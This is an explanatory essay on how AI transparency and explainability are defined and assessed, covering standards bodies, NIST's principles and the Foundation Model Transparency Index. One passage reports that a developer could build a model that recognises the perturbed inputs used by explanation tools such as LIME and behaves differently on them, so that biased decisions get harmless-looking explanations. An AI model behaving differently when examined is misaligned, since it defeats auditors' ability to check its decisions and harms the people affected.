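# Assessing the transparency and explainability of AI systems

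## Disclosure, explanation and how to judge an assessment

Regulators, researchers and customers look for transparency and explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system is transparent to the extent that outsiders can inspect it and learn what it is for, what data went into it, how its makers tested it and where it fails. It is explainable to the extent that someone can say why it produced a particular result. Both became pressing when banks, insurers and employers began to use models that even their builders cannot fully understand. Lawmakers now demand some of each, but it is less clear whether anyone can reliably judge that an organisation has supplied them.

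A refused loan shows how much ground the two words cover. Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, the record of a discussion among officials, companies and academics in Singapore, describes an applicant named Alice whose bank uses an AI system to assess loans, and who receives a rejection without reasons. Suppose that she earns £30,000 a year and once missed a payment on an earlier debt. The bank could tell her any of the following:

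- A statistical model assessed her application.
- The bank trained the model on the repayment records of earlier customers.
- Its staff tested the model on loans left out of the training data and recorded how often the forecasts were wrong.
- Her income and her missed payment counted most in the result.
- With an income of £45,000 she would have got the loan.

The statements about the model's use, training data and tests are disclosure, meaning facts that people publish or hand over about an AI system. An official could have written them before Alice applied, and could send the same text to every applicant. The statements about her income and her missed payment belong to a model-level explanation, which is an account of why a particular model produced a particular output, drawn from the model's own behaviour or workings. Nobody can make these statements without running the model on her application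 or reading its inner rules. The remark about £45,000 is a counterfactual, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the decision. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper about AI in finance, quotes an example with the same two incomes.

A bank can supply either disclosure or explanation without the other. It could publish a hundred pages on its data and tests without telling Alice why it refused her application, or send her an accurate list of reasons and keep the data secret. The difference matters most when the fault lies in the data. Chen raises the possibility that a bias in the training data caused the refusal, in which case it would go on harming other applicants. A list of the factors in Alice's case might hint at such a bias, but someone would have to know what the training data contained, and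 probably look at many other decisions, to establish it.

Writers often don't separate disclosure from explanation. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, divides explanations into process-based and outcome-based. The process-based ones cover how a team collected its data, chose its model and set up its procedures for giving reasons, which is disclosure under the definitions above.

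### No common definition

Transparency is the broader quality, and disclosure and explanation both serve it. Some sources use the terms differently. Chen treats transparency and explainability as separate aims, but notes that some people count one as part of the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also keeps them apart. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the EU's AI Act. They found that all but one included the explanation of outputs under transparency, but concluded that no two had fully compatible ideas of what transparency is.

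Official definitions of explainability differ even more clearly. In 2021 five US financial regulators (the Federal Reserve, the CFPB, the FDIC, the NCUA and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC) consulted the industry about AI. Their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* defines explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", without mentioning people. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the OCC's own definition from the same year concerns how far bank personnel reasonably understand an AI system's processes and outcomes.

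The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, puts transparency and explainability under a single heading in the current text of its AI principles (OECD, 2024). It asks those who build and run AI to give plain information, "where feasible and useful", about the data, factors, processes or logic behind a decision, so that the people affected can understand the result. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines explainability differently. A footnote to its 2023 *Model risk management principles for banks* defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in nontechnical terms. The PRA amended the principles in April 2026, but the Bank of England's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) show no change to that footnote.

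Suppose Alice's bank holds a correct but technical chart of how each item in her application raised or lowered her score. On a plain reading, the bank meets the five American regulators' joint definition, and it meets the OCC's own version if its staff can read the chart. It meets the PRA's definition only once someone can explain the chart in ordinary words, and the OECD's only once Alice receives that explanation.

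The related term "interpretability" does not help define explainability, because sources use the two terms inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, and they point out that NIST uses the terms the other way round. They define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, which is the most useful definition for comparing cases. They add that this is a matter of degree, so an assessor will often have to answer "to a certain extent" rather than yes or no.

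That definition combines two demands, faithfulness and intelligibility, and an explanation can meet one without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a given input. Intelligibility is whether the recipient can understand and use the explanation. If the bank tells Alice that her application failed because her income was too low, when the real reason was her postcode, she will understand the explanation but be misled by it. If the bank sends her every number inside the model, the information will be accurate but she won't be able to use it. Chen also makes this point about handing over a model's parameters.

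### Who needs which account

Developers mostly want an explanation to help them find and fix errors, so they need a global one, which describes how the model behaves across all cases. Alice needs a local explanation, about her own application. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues place regulators' needs closer to those of developers, because supervisors care more about the pattern of decisions than about any single refusal. In Chen's account, regulators also want a good deal of information that is disclosure rather than explanation, such as evidence that the developer respected privacy and copyright and that the model performs fairly and safely.

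If the bank bought the model, it depends on the developer to say what data went into it, how it is built, when it changes and where it fails. Chen therefore describes a chain of duties in which developers must give an account of their models to the organisations that deploy them, and those organisations must give a simpler account to the public. Regulators can ask for both accounts.

The most useful explanation for Alice depends on whether she wants to reapply to the bank or complain about its decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in which an insurer tells a driver that driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on the premium, the type of vehicle for 30% and location for 20%. This is an attribution, a set of numbers showing how much each input contributed to a model's output. It would help a customer who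 suspects that the company considered something it should not have, but it gives little guidance on how to get a better price. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may work better for laypeople, such as telling a mortgage applicant that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. That tells the applicant what to change, but a lender could truthfully give this explanation without disclosing that an improper factor also counted.

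Strictly speaking, the loan officer is the system's user, not Alice. Genovesi and colleagues separate users from affected non-users, such as job candidates whose papers a recruiter runs through a ranking tool. All seven texts they compare treat transparency as dependent on the audience, and six cover affected non-users. Only four explicitly cover testing and auditing bodies, and only two, the AI Act and a German specification, treat regulators as a separate audience. The drafters seem to have thought more about the people affected by a system than about the auditors and regulators who would have to check what those people are told.

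### Models that people can read, and models they explain afterwards

Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. Suppose Alice's bank uses a scorecard that gives two points for every £10,000 of income, takes off three for each missed payment, and approves applicants who reach six. Alice earns £30,000 and has missed one payment, so she scores 6 − 3 = 3 and is refused. Anyone with the scorecard can see why, and can work out that she would have been approved with an income of £45,000 (9 − 3 = 6) or with no missed payments (6 − 0 = 6). Both counterfactuals are true, so even with a fully readable model, someone at the bank has to choose which one to send her.

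Pérez-Cruz and colleagues count two common types of model as readable in this way: decision trees, which sort each case through a series of if-then questions, and generalised additive models, which set out how each input relates to the prediction. They cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a tree with hundreds of branches is hard to follow as a whole, even though each branch can be read. They also expect that supervisors' staff may struggle even with readable models.

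A deep neural network contains nothing comparable that a person can read. It can have more parameters, or adjustable numbers, than training examples, and these interact in ways that nobody can reduce to a rule about income or missed payments. For such models, analysts use post hoc methods, which they apply after the model has produced its output. An analyst using LIME makes slightly altered copies of Alice's application, runs the model on each copy, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simpler model's weights then serve as the explanation. SHAP, another widely used method, attributes part of the prediction to each input. Counterfactual methods search for the smallest change to the application that would turn a refusal into an approval.

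The scorecard is its own explanation, so the bank's account of it is faithful as long as the bank copies it out correctly. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model and can have errors of its own. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that it may misstate what the model did, that a small change in the application may produce a drastically different explanation, and that what holds for one group of cases may fail for a wider one. A wrong explanation can also look plausible. Large language models are difficult to explain for a further reason, which is that they generate text by picking each word partly at random. The same input can therefore lead to different outputs, and chance is part of the reason for any particular one.

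Requiring interpretable models wherever the stakes are high would be the simplest rule, but whether it would reduce accuracy is disputed. Chen records the usual objection that decision trees and regression models tend to be less accurate, so a strict rule would limit banks to weaker models in the cases that matter most. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, as reported by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, hold that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. A bank should therefore measure the loss of accuracy for each use before citing it as a reason to use a complex model.

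Transparency and explainability have drawbacks besides lost accuracy. Someone has to build the explanation tools and the screens or letters that show customers the results. Post hoc methods also take computing power, since an analyst may have to run the model many times to explain one decision. Staff must write and check documentation and answer questions about it, and the authorities must train their own staff to understand what firms submit. Chen describes the further worry that hackers could use published details to work out the training data or rebuild the model, and that rivals could learn trade secrets. Disclosure probably takes the most work when a developer releases or changes a model, while explanation takes work each time someone has to explain a decision.

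### Five questions about an assessment

Judgements about disclosure and explanation range from a supervisor's opinion to a numerical score, and some deserve much more trust than others. Five questions can help readers compare them.

1. Is the object agreed? Two assessors who start from the OECD's and the American regulators' definitions of explainability could examine Alice's bank with equal care and disagree, because they were looking for different things.
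2. Do different assessors get the same score? Genovesi and colleagues had at least two people rate each of their seven texts, and took disagreements to a group of at least five. Where the group could not fully agree, they marked the item "unclear". They were only judging whether a text covered a given topic, which is a good deal easier than judging whether an explanation is any good.
3. Does anyone check the score against a known truth? An inspector with access to the bank's files can compare them with what the bank has published about its training data. For the scorecard, the truth about Alice's refusal is on the card. For a neural network nobody holds a separate record of the real reasons, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
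4. Is there a pass mark? A score of 60 out of 100 settles nothing unless someone has said what is enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that the acceptable level of explainability depends on the context and on the assessor's requirements.
5. Does anyone enforce it? A US lender that refuses credit must by law give the main reasons in an adverse action notice or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, whereas many published standards are voluntary.

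An assessment is mature to the extent that the answers to these questions are yes. The questions are meant for comparing the cases that follow. No regulator or standards body has issued them as a set, and someone with other purposes might reasonably choose different ones. The answers do not add up to a total, because legislators can enforce a duty that nobody knows how to measure, and researchers can precisely measure something for which no one has set a pass mark. A mature assessment can also have little value. Any two assessors could check in a minute whether Alice's bank has published a document about its model, and agree on the answer, without learning whether the document is useful to her.

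## What the international standards ask for

Standards bodies try to settle what a term means and how to test for it, so their documents are a good place to start applying the five questions. In late 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published an International Standard on transparency and a technical specification on explainability, both through their joint subcommittee on AI. A technical specification has a lower status than a full International Standard.

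### A list of facts and a catalogue of methods

ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), numbered 12792, appeared in November 2025. It treats a system as transparent when the people concerned receive relevant information about it, and sorts that information into four levels:

- **Context:** labour practices, consumer needs and environmental effects.
- **System:** intended purposes, limitations, uses to avoid, and testing.
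- **Model:** the technique and algorithm, computing costs and the data used.
- **Dataset:** where the data came from, its biases, and how staff prepared and maintain it.

Alice's bank would describe the purpose of its loan system at the system level and the origin of its repayment records at the dataset level. Nearly all of what the standard describes is disclosure. It gives companies, customers and auditors common names for the items and is meant to help them work out what information they need, but it sets no minimum that a company must publish. It is also meant as a basis for later standards for particular industries, regions or technologies.

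ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), or TS 6254, appeared two months earlier. It defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour. It covers what groups such as developers, auditors, regulators and affected people want from explanations, and when in a system's life its makers should think about them. It then gives a long, explicitly non-exhaustive list of methods, with separate headings for post hoc methods and for models that people can read.

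ISO issues a technical specification when the subject is still under technical development, or when it cannot yet agree on an International Standard. It publishes these specifications for immediate use and feedback, and may later turn them into full standards. Either reason could apply to TS 6254, and both suggest that explainability is less settled than transparency. But the higher status of 12792 doesn't make it stricter. ISO standards are voluntary, and a committee can probably agree on names for disclosures more easily than on a test of explanations.

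The definitions in ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft of TS 6254 show why such a test is hard to write. The draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the information played any part in it. Either counts as an explanation if people can understand it. If the bank blames Alice's income for a refusal that was really due to her postcode, this would still count as an explanation, provided her income was low enough to justify a refusal.

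The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes predicted from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Measuring this would expose some false explanations but not all. If most people in Alice's postcode have low incomes, a rule about income would correctly predict most of the refusals while naming the wrong cause.

### Grades for five audiences

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, has gone further towards scoring transparency. In March 2022 it published standard 7001 (IEEE, 2022), which sets out levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from robots to chatbots. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the standard's drafters, describes an earlier draft. Under that draft, a system could score from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five audiences: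 users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. An assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has the feature that a level requires.

For the users of a robot, the levels in the draft were:

1. A manual sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances.
2. The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation.
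3. The robot can answer the question "why did you just do that?"
4. The robot can answer questions of the form "what would you do if …?"
5. The drafters left this level undefined.

A manufacturer can meet the first two levels with disclosures written before anyone buys the robot. Level 3 requires an explanation of a particular action. These user levels are not cumulative, so a robot could meet level 3 without having a manual.

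Winfield and colleagues assess RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet-connected chatbot. The table gives their results. Its last column shows what the next level would add, based partly on their second example, a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals.

| Audience | Level met | Evidence | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents and an interactive online guide | An answer to "why did you just do that?" |
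| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot | Signs of where its sensors are, and public information on the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate and a description of the system and its validation | A simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
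| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment | Processes for ethical governance |

RoboTED does fairly well without ever explaining its actions. In 2021 the drafters considered user levels 3 and 4 to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. A chatbot today would readily answer a "why" question, and an assessor who saw it do so could award level 3. The draft's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, but the drafters give no procedure for checking whether an answer is true. They also record a debate about whether a plain log might be better than an explanation, since a system that interprets its own behaviour can introduce errors.

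The minimum for compliance is level 1 for a single audience, so a user manual would be enough. The drafters say it would be misleading to call a system compliant without giving its level for each audience. They leave the choice of level to an assessment of the ethical risks. In the vacuum-cleaner example, the manufacturer aims for level 3 for accident investigators and rejects levels 4 and 5 because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn.

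The standard covers loan systems, but it would do little for Alice. She is not the system's user, so she presumably counts as a member of the public. At the lowest level for the public, a system identifies itself as a machine. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. A bank could meet those levels without telling her why it refused her application.

### NIST's four principles

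NIST's main contribution on explainability is a report rather than a standard. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a system intended to be explainable should follow four principles:

- **Explanation:** it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand those explanations.
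- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The second principle corresponds to intelligibility and the third to faithfulness. The fourth would require a program that identifies birds to decline to name a species when someone shows it an apple.

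The principles do not specify how to measure whether a system meets them. The first sets no standard of quality, so even a false or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. For the second, Phillips and colleagues survey methods that other researchers have tried. Some ask people to predict a model's output for a new case, or how the output would change if the input did. Others test whether explanations help people with a task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. For the third, Phillips and colleagues survey tests of faithfulness, many of which alter the inputs that an explanation identifies as important and measure how much the output changes. They do not discuss how to evaluate knowledge limits, because they knew of little work on the subject.

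The report sets no pass mark either, though it considers human performance as a baseline. It concludes that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable, so matching human performance could be an easy test.

### The unfinished European standard

A voluntary standard can have legal effect in the EU. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. This applies only after the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards.

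CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on transparency is prEN 18229-2, the second part of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is meant to contain requirements as well as terminology and guidance, and to apply in every sector. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under development in July 2026.

The plan for the document has changed more than once. An early version put logging, transparency and human oversight into a single part, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. In March 2026 ISS registered a project that combined transparency with human oversight, but by July each had a separate part. The parts on logging and human oversight have gone out for comment. CEN-CENELEC sent the first to its members in May, and the German standards institute, DIN, set a deadline of 7 October for comments on the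 second.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 and called for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Even if that target is met, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will review the standards before deciding whether to publish their references. Until it publishes them, providers have no harmonised standard to show how much transparency satisfies the Act's high-risk rules, which EU lawmakers have postponed. CEN-CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 12792 as a European standard in November 2025, but adoption alone does not create the legal presumption of conformity.

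### What researchers use instead

There is no agreed test for transparency, so researchers have devised their own. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025) reviews 28 peer-reviewed studies, found through a search of five databases, that proposed or applied a way to evaluate transparency. Checklists were the most common method, with nine studies, followed by scenario-based qualitative assessments, with five. In 23 of the studies, researchers applied their method to a real system, dataset or use case. Nine studies concerned healthcare, so the evidence for other fields, such as lending, is thinner.

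Nineteen of the 28 studies referred to legal or ethical frameworks, but few linked their criteria to specific obligations. A company could therefore complete a checklist inspired by the AI Act without learning which of the Act's obligations it had met. Karanxha and Ofem also found persistent gaps in benchmarking, which make it hard to know whether one method is better than another.

Their review excluded studies that dealt only with explainability, so it has little on how researchers judge individual explanations. They also stopped searching after ten irrelevant results in a row, so they may have missed relevant work. They are developing their own registry of transparency records, which gives them some incentive to find the existing methods inadequate.

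### The five questions applied

| Document | Agreed object? | Repeatable score? | Check against the truth? | Pass mark? | Enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Yes, a list of information | No | Possible, using a company's files | No | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Partly, with an open-ended list of methods | Guidance on evaluation | Partly, through behavioural accuracy in the 2025 draft | No | Voluntary |
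| IEEE 7001 | Yes, for each audience | Levels 0 to 5 | Checks that a feature exists, not that its answers are true | Level 1 for one audience | Voluntary |
| NIST's principles | Yes, but deliberately broad | No | Only through other researchers' methods | No | Voluntary |
| prEN 18229-2 | Still in draft | Still in draft | Still in draft | Requirements planned | Legal weight if the Commission publishes its reference |

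IEEE 7001 comes closest to a mature assessment, but Winfield and colleagues illustrate it with fictional products and report no trial in which separate assessors graded the same system. Some outside checking is available through a voluntary certification programme that covers transparency, described in IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

The table also doesn't show that the documents disagree about how explainability relates to transparency. IEEE 7001 treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can follow, while ISO/IEC defines the two separately. Two assessors using different standards could therefore each apply an agreed definition and still assess different things.

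These documents set no demanding pass mark. Similarly, a German specification that Genovesi and colleagues studied describes how trustworthy a product is without setting a minimum. Someone else, probably a regulator, therefore has to decide how much trustworthiness is enough for each use.

### Whether to specify the source of an explanation

A company can follow any of the four published documents without telling customers whether an explanation comes from a readable model or from a post hoc tool. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Policy* that policy should make this distinction, especially when the stakes are high. Many post hoc explanations come from surrogate models, such as the one LIME fits, which only approximate the original model. Phillips and colleagues describe a more troubling possibility, in which a developer builds a model that detects the altered inputs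 used by tools such as LIME and treats them differently from real cases. The tool then reports harmless reasons for biased decisions. Witzel and colleagues might gain from stricter rules, since they all work for PolyML, an AI company with its own technique for building explainable models, but their concern about surrogate models doesn't depend on that technique.

Requiring readable models would be a much stronger step, and there are good arguments against it. Readable models may be less accurate, though this is disputed, and they do not guarantee understanding. In an experiment on house prices cited by Phillips and colleagues, people could predict the output of a less transparent model better than that of a more transparent one, perhaps because the more transparent model gave them too much information. A prescribed method might also become outdated. The drafters of IEEE 7001 specified the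 kinds of transparency they wanted and let designers choose how to provide them. Witzel and colleagues exclude generative AI from their proposals, so their argument does not settle what to require of chatbots.

Most of these objections don't apply to a rule that only requires companies to state which kind of explanation they are giving. Companies already know which kind it is, auditors can check by inspecting the system, and TS 6254 supplies the categories. Regulators could use the label to identify which explanations need testing against the model, though it would not make post hoc explanations more faithful.

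## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how transparent they are about their foundation models, and the scores are public. Foundation models are the large models behind chatbots and image generators. A company trains such a model once and then builds it into many products. The EU's AI Act calls them general-purpose AI models. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities started the index in October 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition, published in December 2025.

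### How the researchers score a company

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids them to do and how it handles incidents.

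In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models against every indicator. Seven agreed and had four to six weeks to report. The researchers then chose six more companies they thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and searched those companies' websites and technical papers themselves. They also ran an AI agent on the same sources. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. Some of what it returned was irrelevant, so the researchers reviewed its findings and did all the scoring themselves.

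Two researchers marked each company on each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people giving points at random, at the same overall rate as the researchers, would agree about half the time, so the researchers' agreement is good evidence that the marks are repeatable.

Each company then saw its marks and had a week to send a first reply. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and scores rose by 9.7 points. This increase is nearly a quarter of the final average score, so a company's score depends partly on how much work it puts into the exercise.

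### What earns a point

One indicator gives a company a point for disclosing both the type and number of chips used in a particular model's final training run. In the *IBM Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), IBM reported using 768 Nvidia H100 chips and earned the point. Meta named the chip it used for Llama 4 and gave a total of 7.38 million chip-hours, but did not earn the point because it did not give the number of chips. The entry in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is "Not disclosed".

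Other indicators need more judgement. One covers how a company acquires its training data, and lists methods such as downloading existing datasets, crawling the web and licensing. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the Israeli company AI21 Labs said in one sentence that it used publicly available data, licensed data, data generated by models and, with permission, data from its own products. The scorers gave it the point. OpenAI, also in one sentence, listed public information, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The scorers found this unclear and gave no point. OpenAI introduced its list with the word "including", which leaves room for other sources. But AI21 didn't say whether it crawled the web or downloaded existing datasets, which the rule treats as separate methods, so the two answers are more similar than their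 scores suggest.

A company can also earn points by explaining why it cannot provide the requested information. IBM earned one point for stating that a contract prevents it from revealing what it pays one of its data suppliers, and another for stating that it has no process for giving the general public free access credits. Such answers are more useful than silence, but the contract answer still does not tell the public how much IBM pays.

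All points count equally. A chart of a company's internal teams is worth as much as a published test of its model's risks, so two companies with the same total may be open about very different things.

### The 2025 results

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The table gives the 2025 scores. "Open" in the second column means anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

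| Company and model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 | −5 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 | −2 |
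| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | Company | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 | New |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 | New |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 | New |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 | New |

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They also disclosed little about how people use their models (25%), computing power (26%), and the models' impact, meaning who uses them and in which products (29%). Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental effects. Scores were much higher for release practices and acceptable-use policies, at 69% each. Wan and colleagues expect disclosure about training data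 to improve, because the AI Act requires companies to publish summaries of it.

Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only IBM and AI21 released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. Only four companies tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release.

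The researchers set no pass mark, and companies take part voluntarily, so the main penalty for secrecy is a low ranking. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top.

They also conclude that low scores mostly reflect each company's own priorities, since IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM shows that full disclosure is possible, but it may have risked less by disclosing. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and it sells to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask about training data. Google argues that exact computing figures, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help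 competitors and attackers work out its methods. Companies facing copyright lawsuits have another reason not to disclose their data. Wan and colleagues note that developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it.

### Open weights are a different thing

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary of the index by four of its makers, distinguishes "open" from "transparent", which people often use as synonyms. A model is open if the public can get its weights, while a company is transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Releasing the weights earns a company one point in the index. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, test it and study its internal workings, all of which help explain its outputs. But the weights don't include a list of the training data or a record of the tests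 the company ran before release.

The five companies with open weights averaged 50 points in 2025, and the other eight averaged 35. IBM accounts for most of that gap. Without it, the open group would average 39. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, probably the most influential developers of open models, all scored below the overall average, while Writer came second without releasing its weights. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also found that open models lacked transparency. None of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

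### Did transparency fall?

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, and HAI's headline is that transparency is declining. But the researchers also changed the index between those years. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same. Fifty-five were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. They deliberately made several of these stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in the later stages of training. Some changes made indicators less strict, such as asking for only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

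The set of companies also changed, and the four newcomers, which averaged 21.5 points, pulled the overall average down. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points on average, under mostly harder rules.

The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This matters because companies that write their own reports can reveal facts that no outsider could find. These companies averaged 54 points in 2025, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Part of that gap probably exists because secretive companies are less willing to take part. On six indicators that the researchers could check from public material for both groups, the companies that wrote their own reports still scored higher, but only by 4.6 points to 3.5.

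All nine returning companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Among the other seven, the average score fell by only one or two points, because big gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset losses at the remaining five.

Much of the earlier rise in the average score, from 37 to 58, also came from a change in procedure, though companies did disclose more. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

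Better evidence of a decline comes from cases where a company once answered a question and then stopped:

- AI21 reported 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data for its 2024 model, as Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) records. It gave no figure for the 2025 model, and also stopped reporting computing power, energy use and carbon emissions.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
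- Meta listed the kinds of content that it had restricted in Llama 2, but published no similar list for Llama 4, and no technical report either.

The question about data size hardly changed between the two editions, so stricter wording doesn't explain AI21's silence. But even these comparisons are between different models, so the companies failed to publish facts about a newer product rather than withdrawing facts about an old one. A lost point can also exaggerate the loss of information. Meta disclosed the number of chips in 2024 and total chip-hours in 2025, and lost its hardware point, although chip-hours are arguably the better guide to how much computing a model took.

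These cases support the claim that several large developers disclosed less about their newest models on particular subjects, a narrower claim than the headline. The 17-point drop does not measure how much less the whole industry disclosed.

### Nobody checks whether the answers are true

The researchers give points for what a company publishes without verifying it, so figures that appear inconsistent can still earn points. IBM reports that it trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. If all the chips had run throughout, the total would have been about 2.2 million. Long periods when many chips were idle could explain the difference, but IBM gives no explanation, and the scorers awarded the points for both answers. IBM also calculated its energy, carbon and water figures from the lower total, so any error in that total would affect them too.

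There are other reasons for some caution about IBM's score of 95. Nearly all of its answers follow the format of the sample answers the researchers sent out, which suggests that a company can learn to score well. The Stanford centres behind the index also have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it did not affect the scores. Because CRFM publishes the answers and marks, outsiders can check the scoring, though not the facts behind the answers.

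The same limit applies to safety. In 2025 Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for publishing tests of how well their safety measures work. The point means only that the results are public, and they could still be wrong or leave out something important. The researchers also count only what a company has published or submitted, so contrary findings by a journalist or an outside auditor would not lower its score.

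### No points for explaining an output

A company could score 100 without explaining why its model gave a particular answer. The closest indicator covers whether users can see a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The researchers check whether that text is available, but not whether it accurately reflects what the model did. If Alice's bank had built its loan system on IBM's model, she could use the index to find out how much water IBM used to train it, but not why the bank refused her.

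### What the scoring costs

The 2025 edition took eight authors about a year, from designing the indicators in January to publication in December, though they do not say how many hours they worked. Gathering information on six companies by hand took weeks of effort. The AI agent could reduce that work, but experts still had to decide which of its findings were relevant, and the authors spent much of the year designing indicators, scoring companies and corresponding with them.

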